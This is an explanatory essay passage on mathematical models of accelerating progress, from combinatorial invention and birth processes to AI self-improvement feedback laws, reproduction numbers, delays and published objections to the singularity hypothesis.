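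However, if capability is what speeds up research, a limit on capability also limits how often breakthroughs arrive. The waits between them then stop shrinking, so there can't be infinitely many in a finite time. That would be possible with limited capability only if research speed depends on something else that can keep growing, such as the efficiency of computation.

Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, current AI designs might not do well at tasks for which no algorithm can score the answers. Efficiency could therefore, in principle, go to infinity while ability at those tasks levelled off.

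### Why the end date is hard to predict

Chance matters most at the start, when the waits are longest. In the squared process, the series ends an average of 16.4 years after it starts, with a standard deviation of 10.4 years and an 80% chance of ending between about 6.5 and 30 years. The first wait accounts for 92% of the variance.

A good forecast is possible only when little time remains. After three breakthroughs in the squared process, the end is another 2.8 years away on average, give or take about 0.9 years. The 10% process is more predictable because its total time is spread over more waits, but its standard deviation is still 24 years on an average of 110.

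These figures assume the forecaster knows the exact rule for the arrival rate. If each breakthrough raises the rate by 8% instead of 10%, the average end date moves from 110 to 135 years, and if it raises the rate by 12%, the date moves to 93 years.

### A minimum time for each breakthrough

Berestycki warns students that they cannot rule out an explosion in a model just because it would be ridiculous in reality. They have to check whether the model's assumptions produce one, and if they do, the model is a bad one for the application. These birth processes unrealistically assume that the waits between breakthroughs can become arbitrarily short. If breakthroughs came one at a time and each took at least a month, there could be at most 1,200 in a century.

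Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time an AI feedback loop takes to complete one cycle, which he calls the generation time, can approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model never changes.

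Adding a minimum time between doublings to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model prevents computer speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. In Ord's version of the model, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and every doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and speed reaches infinity after four years. If making new chips always takes at least three months, the waits stop shrinking after 3.75 years, and computer speed then doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year.

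Shrinking doubling times are not evidence of a coming singularity. If each breakthrough takes a year, and successive breakthroughs multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but capability is still finite on every date because only one breakthrough happens each year.

The objection is weaker if research runs in parallel, but it still holds. With enough teams, breakthroughs could arrive every day even if each took a month. But if a breakthrough needs at least a month to affect later research, the rate of breakthroughs this month depends only on technology that existed before the month began. That technology was finite, so this month's progress is finite too, and the same reasoning applies to every later month. Ord shows that growth with a fixed delay like this can still be faster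 than exponential.

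## Does combining old inventions into new ones make progress explode?

Most inventions combine earlier ones, as the Wrights' aeroplane did, and each new invention can become part of later combinations. Ten inventions form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs leads to something useful, inventions arrive at a rate that rises with roughly the square of their number. In a birth process with such a rate, the number of inventions reaches infinity in a finite time. Combination would be a reason to expect a singularity if inventors can keep up with the growing number of pairs.

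### The simplest law and its threshold

If *M* is the number of inventions, the simplest combinatorial law is

d*M*/d*t* = *pM*²

where *p* measures how readily pairs produce new inventions. Suppose *M* starts at 100 and *p* is 0.0001 a year, so that inventors add one invention in the first year. After *t* years, *M* is 100/(1 − *t*/100). It takes 50 years to double and another 40 to reach 1,000. It passes 10,000 in year 99 and is infinite in year 100.

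Old inventions also fall out of use. If a fraction *δ* of them becomes obsolete each year, the law becomes

d*M*/d*t* = *pM*² − *δM*

Gains and losses balance when *M* = *δ*/*p*. Below that threshold, the stock shrinks because it has too few pairs to replace the inventions that are lost. With *δ* at 1% a year, the threshold is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 inventions. A society that starts with 110 reaches infinity after about 240 years, while one that starts with 90 has 45 left by then.

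### What chance does to the threshold

The threshold is sharp only because the equation leaves out chance. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010) includes it. In this model, inventions appear in generations. Each invention in the newest generation pairs with every existing invention, and each pair produces a random number of new inventions, *p* on average.

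If inventions last only one generation and chance plays no part, a generation of size *S* produces *pS*² successors, so the process grows only if it starts with more than 1/*p* inventions. Sood and colleagues show that when chance is included, even a single invention can start a line that never dies out, for any *p* above zero. The reason is easiest to see when nothing becomes obsolete, because the stock *N* then grows by at least one per generation as long as the line survives. Each new invention has *pN* successors on average, so if the line lasts long enough, this average rises above one, and from then on the line may well survive forever.

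There is no longer an exact threshold, but a society far below the old one is still almost certain to fail. When *p* is small, the chance that a single invention's line survives is roughly e^(−0.89/*p*), which is about 1 in 7,000 for *p* = 0.1 and about 2 in 10³⁹ for *p* = 0.01.

The few lines that survive stay small for a long time before they take off. With *p* at one in a million, they typically produce one invention per generation at first. Generations of two start to appear after about 1,000 generations, generations of three after about 10,000, and the takeoff comes after about 670,000. Growth is then faster than exponential. With *p* = 0.01, for example, a generation of 200 leads on average to at least 400, then 1,600, 25,600 and 6.6 million. But every generation is finite, so if each takes some minimum time, the model produces explosive growth without a singularity.

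Obsolescence can lengthen the bottleneck. In the model, each old invention disappears with probability *p*/*τ* per generation, so inventions disappear sooner when *τ* is smaller. For lines that start from one invention, Sood and colleagues find a critical value of *τ* of about 0.39. Below it, a surviving line tends to stall until a chance burst of inventions restarts its growth.

They tested their formulas on simulations, not historical data, though they liken the bottleneck to the Dark Ages before the Renaissance. In *Explosive innovation*, a summary for the American Physical Society, Mitra (2010) says it is "anyone's guess" how closely the model explains such changes.

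### Combinations of any size

An invention can also combine more than two earlier ones. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) proposed an equation that covers sets of every size:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + *α*₁ × (single inventions) + *α*₂ × (pairs) + *α*₃ × (sets of three) + …

Each *α* is the chance that a set of that size yields something new in one period, and larger sets have smaller chances. Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this was bound to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff.

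Researchers now call this the TAP equation, after the "theory of the adjacent possible", meaning what existing things make possible next. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) studied several versions and found that they typically produce a long plateau followed by a sharp divergence. In one variant, a phase of exponential growth replaces the plateau, so a slow start is not essential. *Biocosmology* (2022) states that human technology has followed the predicted pattern, but the support it cites is one of the papers that introduced the equation.

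Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, turned the equation into a random process in continuous time. If there are *n* inventions, then in a very short time d*t*

- the chance of gaining one is (*α*₁ × *n* + *α*₂ × pairs + *α*₃ × sets of three + …) d*t*
- the chance of losing one is *μn* d*t*

where *μ* is the rate at which each invention disappears. When *μ* is zero this is a pure birth process, so the test from the previous section applies. The number of pairs alone grows with *n*², which makes the total of the average waits finite. Steel and colleagues prove that the number of inventions reaches infinity in a finite time with probability 1, provided that the initial stock can produce something and that at least one kind of combination works.

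In one worked example, a pair has a 1-in-10,000 chance of yielding an invention per unit of time, a set of three has a 1-in-a-million chance, and so on. With *n* existing inventions, the chances for all sets add up to a rate of 1.01ⁿ − 1. Once *n* is large, each invention raises the rate by about 1%, similar to the birth process where each breakthrough raised it by 10%. Starting from ten inventions, the number of inventions becomes infinite after 241.7 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3. Reaching 100 inventions takes about 195 of those units.

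The total becomes infinite only if time is continuous. Koppl and colleagues' equation adds all of a period's inventions at once, so the total is finite in every period. With the same chances, 5,000 inventions would become about 4 × 10²¹ after one period, and after two the total would have more than 10¹⁹ digits.

Steel and colleagues prove that when inventions can disappear, the process must either explode or die out. In their simulation of the example with *μ* = 0.01, seven of ten runs exploded and three died out, though the exact odds are close to even. Without chance, a stock that starts at ten inventions would always grow, because gains outnumber losses at every size above one. Chance therefore often wipes out a stock that would otherwise have grown, whereas in the model of Sood and colleagues it can save a line that would otherwise have failed. Halving *μ* would reduce the chance of extinction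 to below 1 in 1,000, according to a formula from Steel and colleagues.

The evidence for this model is thin. Steel and colleagues compare it with estimates of world economic output over the past two thousand years, which stay low for most of the period and then rise sharply, but they do not fit the model to those estimates. They acknowledge that an ordinary process would give a similar curve if outside causes, such as mass production and computing, had raised its growth rate over a century or two. Output is also a poor measure of how many inventions there are, because a country can raise it greatly by pumping oil with fairly simple technology.

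Historians could test one of the model's predictions more directly. A few inventions should have enormous numbers of descendants, counting all the later inventions that derive from them, while most should have very few. Steel and colleagues suggested comparing this prediction with patent records but had not yet done so.

### How inventions age

Real inventions often lose their usefulness gradually. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) examines how this affects the date of the singularity, and also varies *k*, the number of earlier inventions combined in each new one. If inventions never lose their usefulness, the rate of invention is proportional to *Nᵏ*, where *N* is the number of inventions so far, and any *k* above 1 leads to a singularity.

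In one version of their model, an invention's usefulness falls as a power of the number of inventions made since. With an ageing exponent *γ* of 0.5, an invention becomes a tenth as useful after 100 later ones and a hundredth as useful after 10,000. Very old inventions therefore still count for a little. The combined usefulness of all inventions grows with *N*^(1−*γ*), so the rate of invention grows with *N*^(*k*(1−*γ*)). A singularity follows if

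*k* > 1/(1 − *γ*)

*γ* must be below 1/2 for inventions that combine two earlier ones, and below 2/3 for those that combine three. Combining more earlier inventions can thus make up for faster ageing.

In the other version, each new invention reduces the usefulness of all older ones by the same percentage, so their combined usefulness has an upper limit, however many there are. If that limit is equivalent to 500 brand-new inventions, and *p* is 0.0001 as before, inventors can never produce more than 0.0001 × 500² = 25 inventions a year, and the total ends up growing in a straight line. At first, while few inventions are old, the curve looks as if it is heading for a singularity. Solé and colleagues compare the growing mass of forgotten inventions to a black hole, because nothing inside it can contribute to new ones.

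They conclude that ageing with a characteristic time scale rules out a singularity. But their equations measure an invention's age by the number of later inventions, and the result depends on that choice. If usefulness instead fell by 1% a year, the effective stock would follow the earlier law with *δ* = 1%, and any stock above the threshold would still reach infinity. Ageing prevents a singularity here because faster invention makes old inventions obsolete faster. That is plausible for computer chips, which newer chips replace, but less so for screws or steel.

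Solé and colleagues compared their ideas with US patents from 1835 to 2010. They plotted the yearly number of patents against the running total and found different patterns in three periods. In the first, during the industrial revolution, patenting rose in proportion to the total, which means exponential growth. In the long middle period, it rose only with the square root of the total, so percentage growth slowed. Only the last period, after about 1980, showed the faster-than-proportional rise that leads to a singularity. The paper gives the exponent for this last period as 2 in one place and 3/2 in another.

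A curve fitted to the last period goes to infinity in 2027. Solé and colleagues warn that choosing the period is difficult, partly because patent-office policy affects patent counts, and that fitting data was not their main aim. The curve has not matched the actual count. It more than quadruples between 2011 and 2024, while the number of patents issued by the US patent office rose by 50%, from 8 million to 12 million.

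### Who tests all the combinations?

The main objection to a combinatorial explosion is that someone has to find out which combinations work. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials before finding a filament for the light bulb. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to turn many potential ideas into usable ones than by our ability to generate them.

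*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on economic models of innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, in which 1% of all pairs are useful. Testing the first 4,950 pairs yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. By period five there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, and in period six there are 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US GDP in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests.

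The pace of invention then depends on how the capacity for testing grows. Suppose the stock follows the simplest combinatorial law, with *M* starting at 100 and *p* = 0.0001, but inventors can test only enough combinations to add 5% to the stock each year. This limit takes effect in year 80, when *M* passes 500 and the law alone would add more than 5% a year. The table compares this case with one that has no limit and one in which a fixed capacity yields at most 25 inventions a year.

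| Year | No limit on testing | Capacity grows with the stock | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 80 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 824 | 750 |
| 100 | infinite | 1,359 | 1,000 |
| 200 | – | about 202,000 | 3,500 |

If people can develop only a limited number of new combinations each year, the number of inventions doesn't explode. It grows exponentially if that limit rises in proportion to the number of existing inventions, and linearly if the limit is fixed. In Weitzman's model, the limit rises because useful ideas increase output, and society spends a constant share of output on research.

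Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the mathematics. Let *H* be the number of untested combinations and *R* the total spending on research. The chance that a combination succeeds, *π*, depends on the spending per combination, *R*/*H*. The number of new ideas is therefore *H* × *π*(*R*/*H*). When *H* is enormous, each combination gets very little money, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to that money, say *c* × *R*/*H*. The number of new ideas is then

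*H* × *c* × *R*/*H* = *cR*

The number of combinations doesn't affect how many are expected to succeed. If it doubles, each combination gets half as much money and is half as likely to succeed.

Steady growth is not guaranteed even then. In Tsur and Zemel's model, society chooses how much to spend on research, and some economies with too little capital stagnate because they never find research worthwhile. Their model therefore also has a threshold, which depends on both capital and the stock of ideas. Weitzman also considered what happens if combining ideas becomes harder or easier over time. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, growth can stop if it becomes harder and reach a singularity if it becomes easier.

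Neither Weitzman's model nor Tsur and Zemel's extension comes with a statistical test. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for about a hundred years. This gives the models some support, because an unlimited explosion would not produce steady growth. But it is weak evidence for a cap on testing, since many other models also predict steady growth.

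### Better inventions instead of more of them

Counting inventions also ignores how good they are. The light bulb was valuable because it was better than the candle, much more than because it gave people a second source of light. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) therefore models each combination's productivity as a random draw, and progress as finding a combination more productive than the current best.

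If the productivity of combinations follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about one combination in two beats a current best of 0, and about one in six beats a current best of 1. Once the best is 5, inventors must examine more than 3 million combinations on average to beat it. But the number of combinations also grows explosively. Twenty ingredients form about a million combinations and forty form about a trillion, though the best of them improves only from about 5 to about 7. In Jones's model, the growing number of combinations offsets the growing difficulty of beating the best one, which produces steady exponential growth.

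This explanation works only if inventors can sort through the possibilities almost for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every combination cost money to examine, progress would slow down, because the number of combinations to examine would grow faster than inventors' budgets. No computer could check every combination, since just 266 ideas form about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Sorting must therefore rely on judgement or theory, though AI might do more of it than people can.

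### A gold rush of inventors

Testing capacity also grows when more people join the search. *The gold-rush effect* (Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues, 2026) attributes sudden collective acceleration to this influx. The study covers 1.43 million European patents and 7.05 million papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy, all from 1980 to 2020. The yearly number of patents and papers grew roughly exponentially, and so did the number of people producing them, while output per active person stayed about the same. But the study counts people as active only in years when they produce something, and leaving out unproductive years makes a stable average easier to find.

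Their model starts with an urn of coloured balls, and each draw stands for a piece of work. A ball of a familiar colour goes back with extra copies, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. Drawing a colour for the first time also adds new colours to the urn, so one discovery makes others possible. The number of colours discovered can never grow faster than the number of draws, and it may grow more slowly as familiar colours accumulate.

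The gold rush comes from two further rules. Each discovery attracts a fixed number of new explorers, estimated at 1.33 for patents and 0.89 for papers, and each explorer makes draws at a constant average rate. More explorers make more discoveries, which attract more explorers, so the total number of discoveries grows exponentially even though individual explorers don't work faster.

Bellina and colleagues report that simulations of the full model follow the data closely. With their estimates, however, their simplified formula predicts about 3.5 million patents and 170 million papers over the forty years, far more than the real numbers. The formula treats every patent and paper as a new combination of topics, but the fitted values imply that only about half of the patents and a quarter of the papers were new combinations.

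It is also uncertain whether discoveries caused the influx of explorers. The main evidence is that their running totals rise together in a nearly straight line. But two running totals that grow for forty years will usually look closely related, and more research funding would have raised both.

Bellina and colleagues also consider a case in which each discovery increases the number of explorers by a fixed percentage. This version has a finite-time singularity, but it does not match the pattern in the data. It also conflicts with the model's rule that new explorers count only once they have produced something, which means there can never be more explorers than pieces of work. If each explorer works at a constant rate, the number of pieces of work can grow no faster than exponentially. A finite-time singularity would require explorers to keep working faster.

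## What changes when a technology does its own research?

The gold-rush model would have a finite-time singularity only if inventors kept working faster, which people can't do for long. A technology that does research might keep speeding up, because each improvement could make it a faster researcher or let the same computers run more copies of it.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

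The argument shows that a better machine could follow, but not how much better it would be or how soon it would arrive. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double AI's efficiency, after which the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later doubling takes half as many papers again as the one before, every doubling lasts three-quarters as long as the previous one. An endless series of doublings would then take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total.

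Good's argument therefore also requires that each gain raise research power by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a version of this premise, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, he argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

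Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems, so more intelligence need not mean more design ability.

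### The growth law

Economists usually express the balance between research power and difficulty with a law that Jones introduced in 1995:

yearly growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, it is usually the amount of research that a given quantity of computing power can do.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* sets the overall pace.
- *λ* is how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.68 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
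- *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, a doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research labour increases.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But Ord explains that if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research labour rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so it rises as technology improves if *λ* is greater than *β*. Equivalently, the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, must be above 1. This *r* is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. (Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, which passes 1 at the same point.)

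In the table, *λ* is 0.75 and technology starts at 1, growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Only *β* differs between the columns.

| Year | *β* = 1, *r* = 0.75 | *β* = 0.75, *r* = 1 | *β* = 0.5, *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 7 | 12 | 33 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 16 | 55 | infinite |
| 24 | 256 | about 163,000 | – |

When *r* is below 1, progress slows but can still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider AI that has just taken over its own research and doubles its software's capacity in a month. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but capacity still grows about 30-fold in under a year. With *r* at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into about 81 days.

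### Assisting, carrying out and choosing the direction

The growth law assumes that AI does all the research. Before it reaches that point, AI can do some of human researchers' tasks or carry out whole projects that people have chosen.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a limit on how much assistance can achieve. Let *H* be the amount of human research labour, *α* the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *s* a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

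*H*/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *s*))

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace one another (*s* = 0) | Limit if they partly can (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human capacity | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A technology that helps with a fixed share of research tasks multiplies research capacity once. After that, growth slows again if ideas keep getting harder to find. The acceleration can continue without limit only if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks to zero.

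Choosing the direction of research may be the last task to be automated. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which both optimists and sceptics distinguished between coming up with research ideas and executing them, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One participant argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few have a very large impact. Two others thought that AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad. If so, an AI that ran experiments a thousand times faster would waste most of its effort unless a person or an AI chose good ideas to test.

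Progress could accelerate a great deal even if people still choose its direction. If choosing makes up 1% of research tasks, the table gives a limit of at least 100 times human capacity. Whether the technology also chooses the direction matters more near that limit, and for how quickly each improvement can lead to the next.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a single developer as one system that includes its staff, its computers and its AI. Capability, *x*, is measured on a logarithmic scale, so it rises by about 0.69 every time the cost of a fixed set of research tasks halves. The model has five other quantities:

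- *r*₀ is the baseline pace of research (unrelated to *r*).
- *a* is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity if nothing gets lost on the way.
- *χ* is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder.
- *τ* is the delay before an improvement returns to research.

The reproduction number is *χa*/*σ*. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if it is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. If *a* is 1, *χ* is 0.75 and *σ* is 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.5, so gains grow.

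Writing *g* for *χa*, and assuming that *g* and *σ* are constant and there is no delay, the speed of progress is

ẋ = *r*₀e^((*g* − *σ*)*x*)

If *g* is greater than *σ*, the solution is *x* = −ln(1 − *r*₀(*g* − *σ*)*t*)/(*g* − *σ*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*r*₀(*g* − *σ*)). With *r*₀ = 0.5 and the values above, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8 years, the same date as in the right-hand column of the first table. The dates match because substituting *A* = e^*x* turns Burtsev's equation into Jones's, with *g* in place of *λ* and *σ* in place of *β*. The reproduction number is then *r*, with an allowance for improvements that never reach the next system.

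*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the response of AI capability to better technology, and the response of research effort to better capability. If the return to research is 1.5 and capability rises in proportion to technology, but a 10% gain in capability raises research effort by only about 5%, the product is 1.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and acceleration doesn't sustain itself. The paper predicts that these responses will strengthen as AI improves, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

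The reproduction number does not depend on the baseline pace *r*₀, so progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. Suppose one developer has *r*₀ = 2 and a reproduction number of 0.5 (*g* = 0.25, *σ* = 0.5), and another has *r*₀ = 0.1 and a reproduction number of 1.5 (*g* = 0.75, *σ* = 0.5). After four years, the first developer's technology has improved 81-fold and the second's 1.5-fold. But without delays, only the second developer's technology reaches a singularity, in year 40.

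Burtsev points out that the reproduction number *χ* can be high even with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous workflow still has a low *χ* if its results fail evaluation or are never incorporated into the next system.

### What a delay does

Suppose that every improvement takes a year to affect research. Each year's progress is then finite, because it depends only on technology that existed when the year began. There is therefore no singularity, whatever the reproduction number, just as there is none when breakthroughs need at least a month to affect later ones.

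The table repeats the case with a reproduction number of 1.5, assuming that research in the first year uses the starting technology.

| Year | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 256 | 21 |
| 8 | infinite | 97 |
| 10 | – | about 710 |
| 12 | – | about 11,000 |

Even with the delay, technology grows about 7-fold between years 8 and 10 and about 16-fold in the next two years, which is explosive growth but not a finite-time singularity.

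Burtsev also shows that a delay limits how fast small gains in *x* can grow. More computing power or staff can speed up this growth, but in each delay period the gains can multiply by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small gain could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Going faster requires a shorter delay or a stronger feedback loop. If people need a week to choose each new direction, the delay can't fall below a week, however fast the AI works. Letting AI choose would remove that minimum, but training and experiments would still take time.

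### When a paradigm runs out

So far *σ* has been constant. Burtsev also considers a research paradigm with a maximum capability, *X*, near which progress gets harder without limit:

*σ* = *β*/(*X* − *x*)

Here *β* controls how sharply difficulty rises. As *x* approaches *X*, the reproduction number falls to zero, so self-amplification always ends within one paradigm.

In Burtsev's simulations, capability starts at 0 and has a maximum of 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Burtsev sets the baseline pace so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years. The delay is six months, *β* is 2, and *χ* rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves.

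| Strength of feedback, *a* | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Feedback far too weak to amplify itself still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With the strongest feedback, the two milestones are less than six months apart. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has directly measured *a*, *β* or how *χ* changes.

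A breakthrough can restart the acceleration by raising the maximum. In the case with *a* = 3, the reproduction number falls below 1 when capability reaches about 0.3, and by 0.5 it is down to 0.75. Suppose a new design then raises the maximum from 1 to 1.5. The room left for improvement doubles, and so does the reproduction number, to 1.5. Gains amplify again until capability reaches about 0.83, when this paradigm starts to run out too. A history of such breakthroughs would show separate bursts of acceleration with slower periods in between. (Burtsev also finds that several developers who share improvements can sustain amplification when none could alone.)

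### Which feedback laws reach infinity?

In Jones's law and Burtsev's simplest equation, growth depends on a fixed power of technology. Ord considers other laws. If technology at level *A* grows by *f*(*A*) a year, a small gain d*A* takes d*A*/*f*(*A*) years. A singularity occurs if and only if the sum of these times, from the starting level to infinity, is finite.

A small change in the growth law can determine whether there is a singularity. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, the *n*th doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so growth is explosive but has no singularity. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × (log *A*)², the time is roughly proportional to 1/*n*², and there is a singularity. Ord describes a plausible way for the first law to arise. The number of AI researchers might rise in proportion to *A*, while each one's contribution rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because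 researchers learn a little from one another. But even a slight rise in the difficulty of research could break this pattern. Ord considers the delay in each feedback loop a much stronger reason to expect explosive growth without a singularity.

Because the test covers the whole curve up to infinity, no measurement over a limited range can settle it. A value of *r* above 1 today is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and a value below 1 can't rule one out, because *r* may change later.

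In the explosion Ord finds most plausible, technology first grows exponentially at human speed, then faster than exponentially as the feedback loop gets shorter. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally levels off near some limit on capability.

Some measures of capability could also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

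Ord thinks none of this makes self-improving AI safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, every year would bring a decade of progress.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad raises five objections to a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first is that such growth would be extraordinary, so the burden of proof is on those who predict it, and showing that it is possible isn't enough. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow down.

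Good ideas become harder to find. According to Thorstad, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

The growth law already includes rising difficulty, however, so the objection depends on how large the effect is. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up that pace while productivity fell 18-fold took about 18 times as much research, or just over four doublings. That is roughly five doublings of technology for each doubling of research, so Thorstad's own example suggests an *r* well above 1. (It isn't an estimate for AI, and making better chips also takes factories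 and capital.)

Thorstad adds that even slightly diminishing returns would become severe when compounded over many cycles. But under the growth law, progress can keep accelerating while they compound. With *r* = 1.5, research is 64 times harder by the time technology has improved 4,096-fold, but growth is still eight times as fast as at the start. The objection succeeds only if *r* falls below 1 along the way, as the reproduction number does near the end of a paradigm in Burtsev's model. That may well happen, but nobody knows how far AI could improve first.

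Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If 90% of an algorithm's running time is eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes only ten times as fast. The same tenfold limit applies to AI that does 90% of research tasks when tasks can't substitute for one another. Eth and Davidson reply that people can concentrate on the bottleneck tasks until AI can do everything, after which no human task remains to be the bottleneck. They accept that limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new system would slow progress. But better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient in the past, so they think both could keep getting faster.

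Physical constraints are another reason for doubt. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson avoid part of this problem by considering only software improvements on existing computers. They agree that physical limits would eventually end the acceleration, but think it might go very far first.

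Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

Ord shows that the chess evidence depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. But defenders of the singularity hypothesis still have to answer Thorstad's challenge by saying which measure of intelligence grows explosively and why that growth would give AI the powers they expect.

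### How many researchers can work at once?

Even millions of AI researchers might not speed up research much if they couldn't divide up the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that growth models have left out this constraint. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

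In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably in several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at the same time. Useful research effort therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them.

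AI research has the same two difficulties. Some computations must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more computers allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one. And a million researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trying every possibility at once is also impossible. An AI model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a storage device large enough to hold them all.

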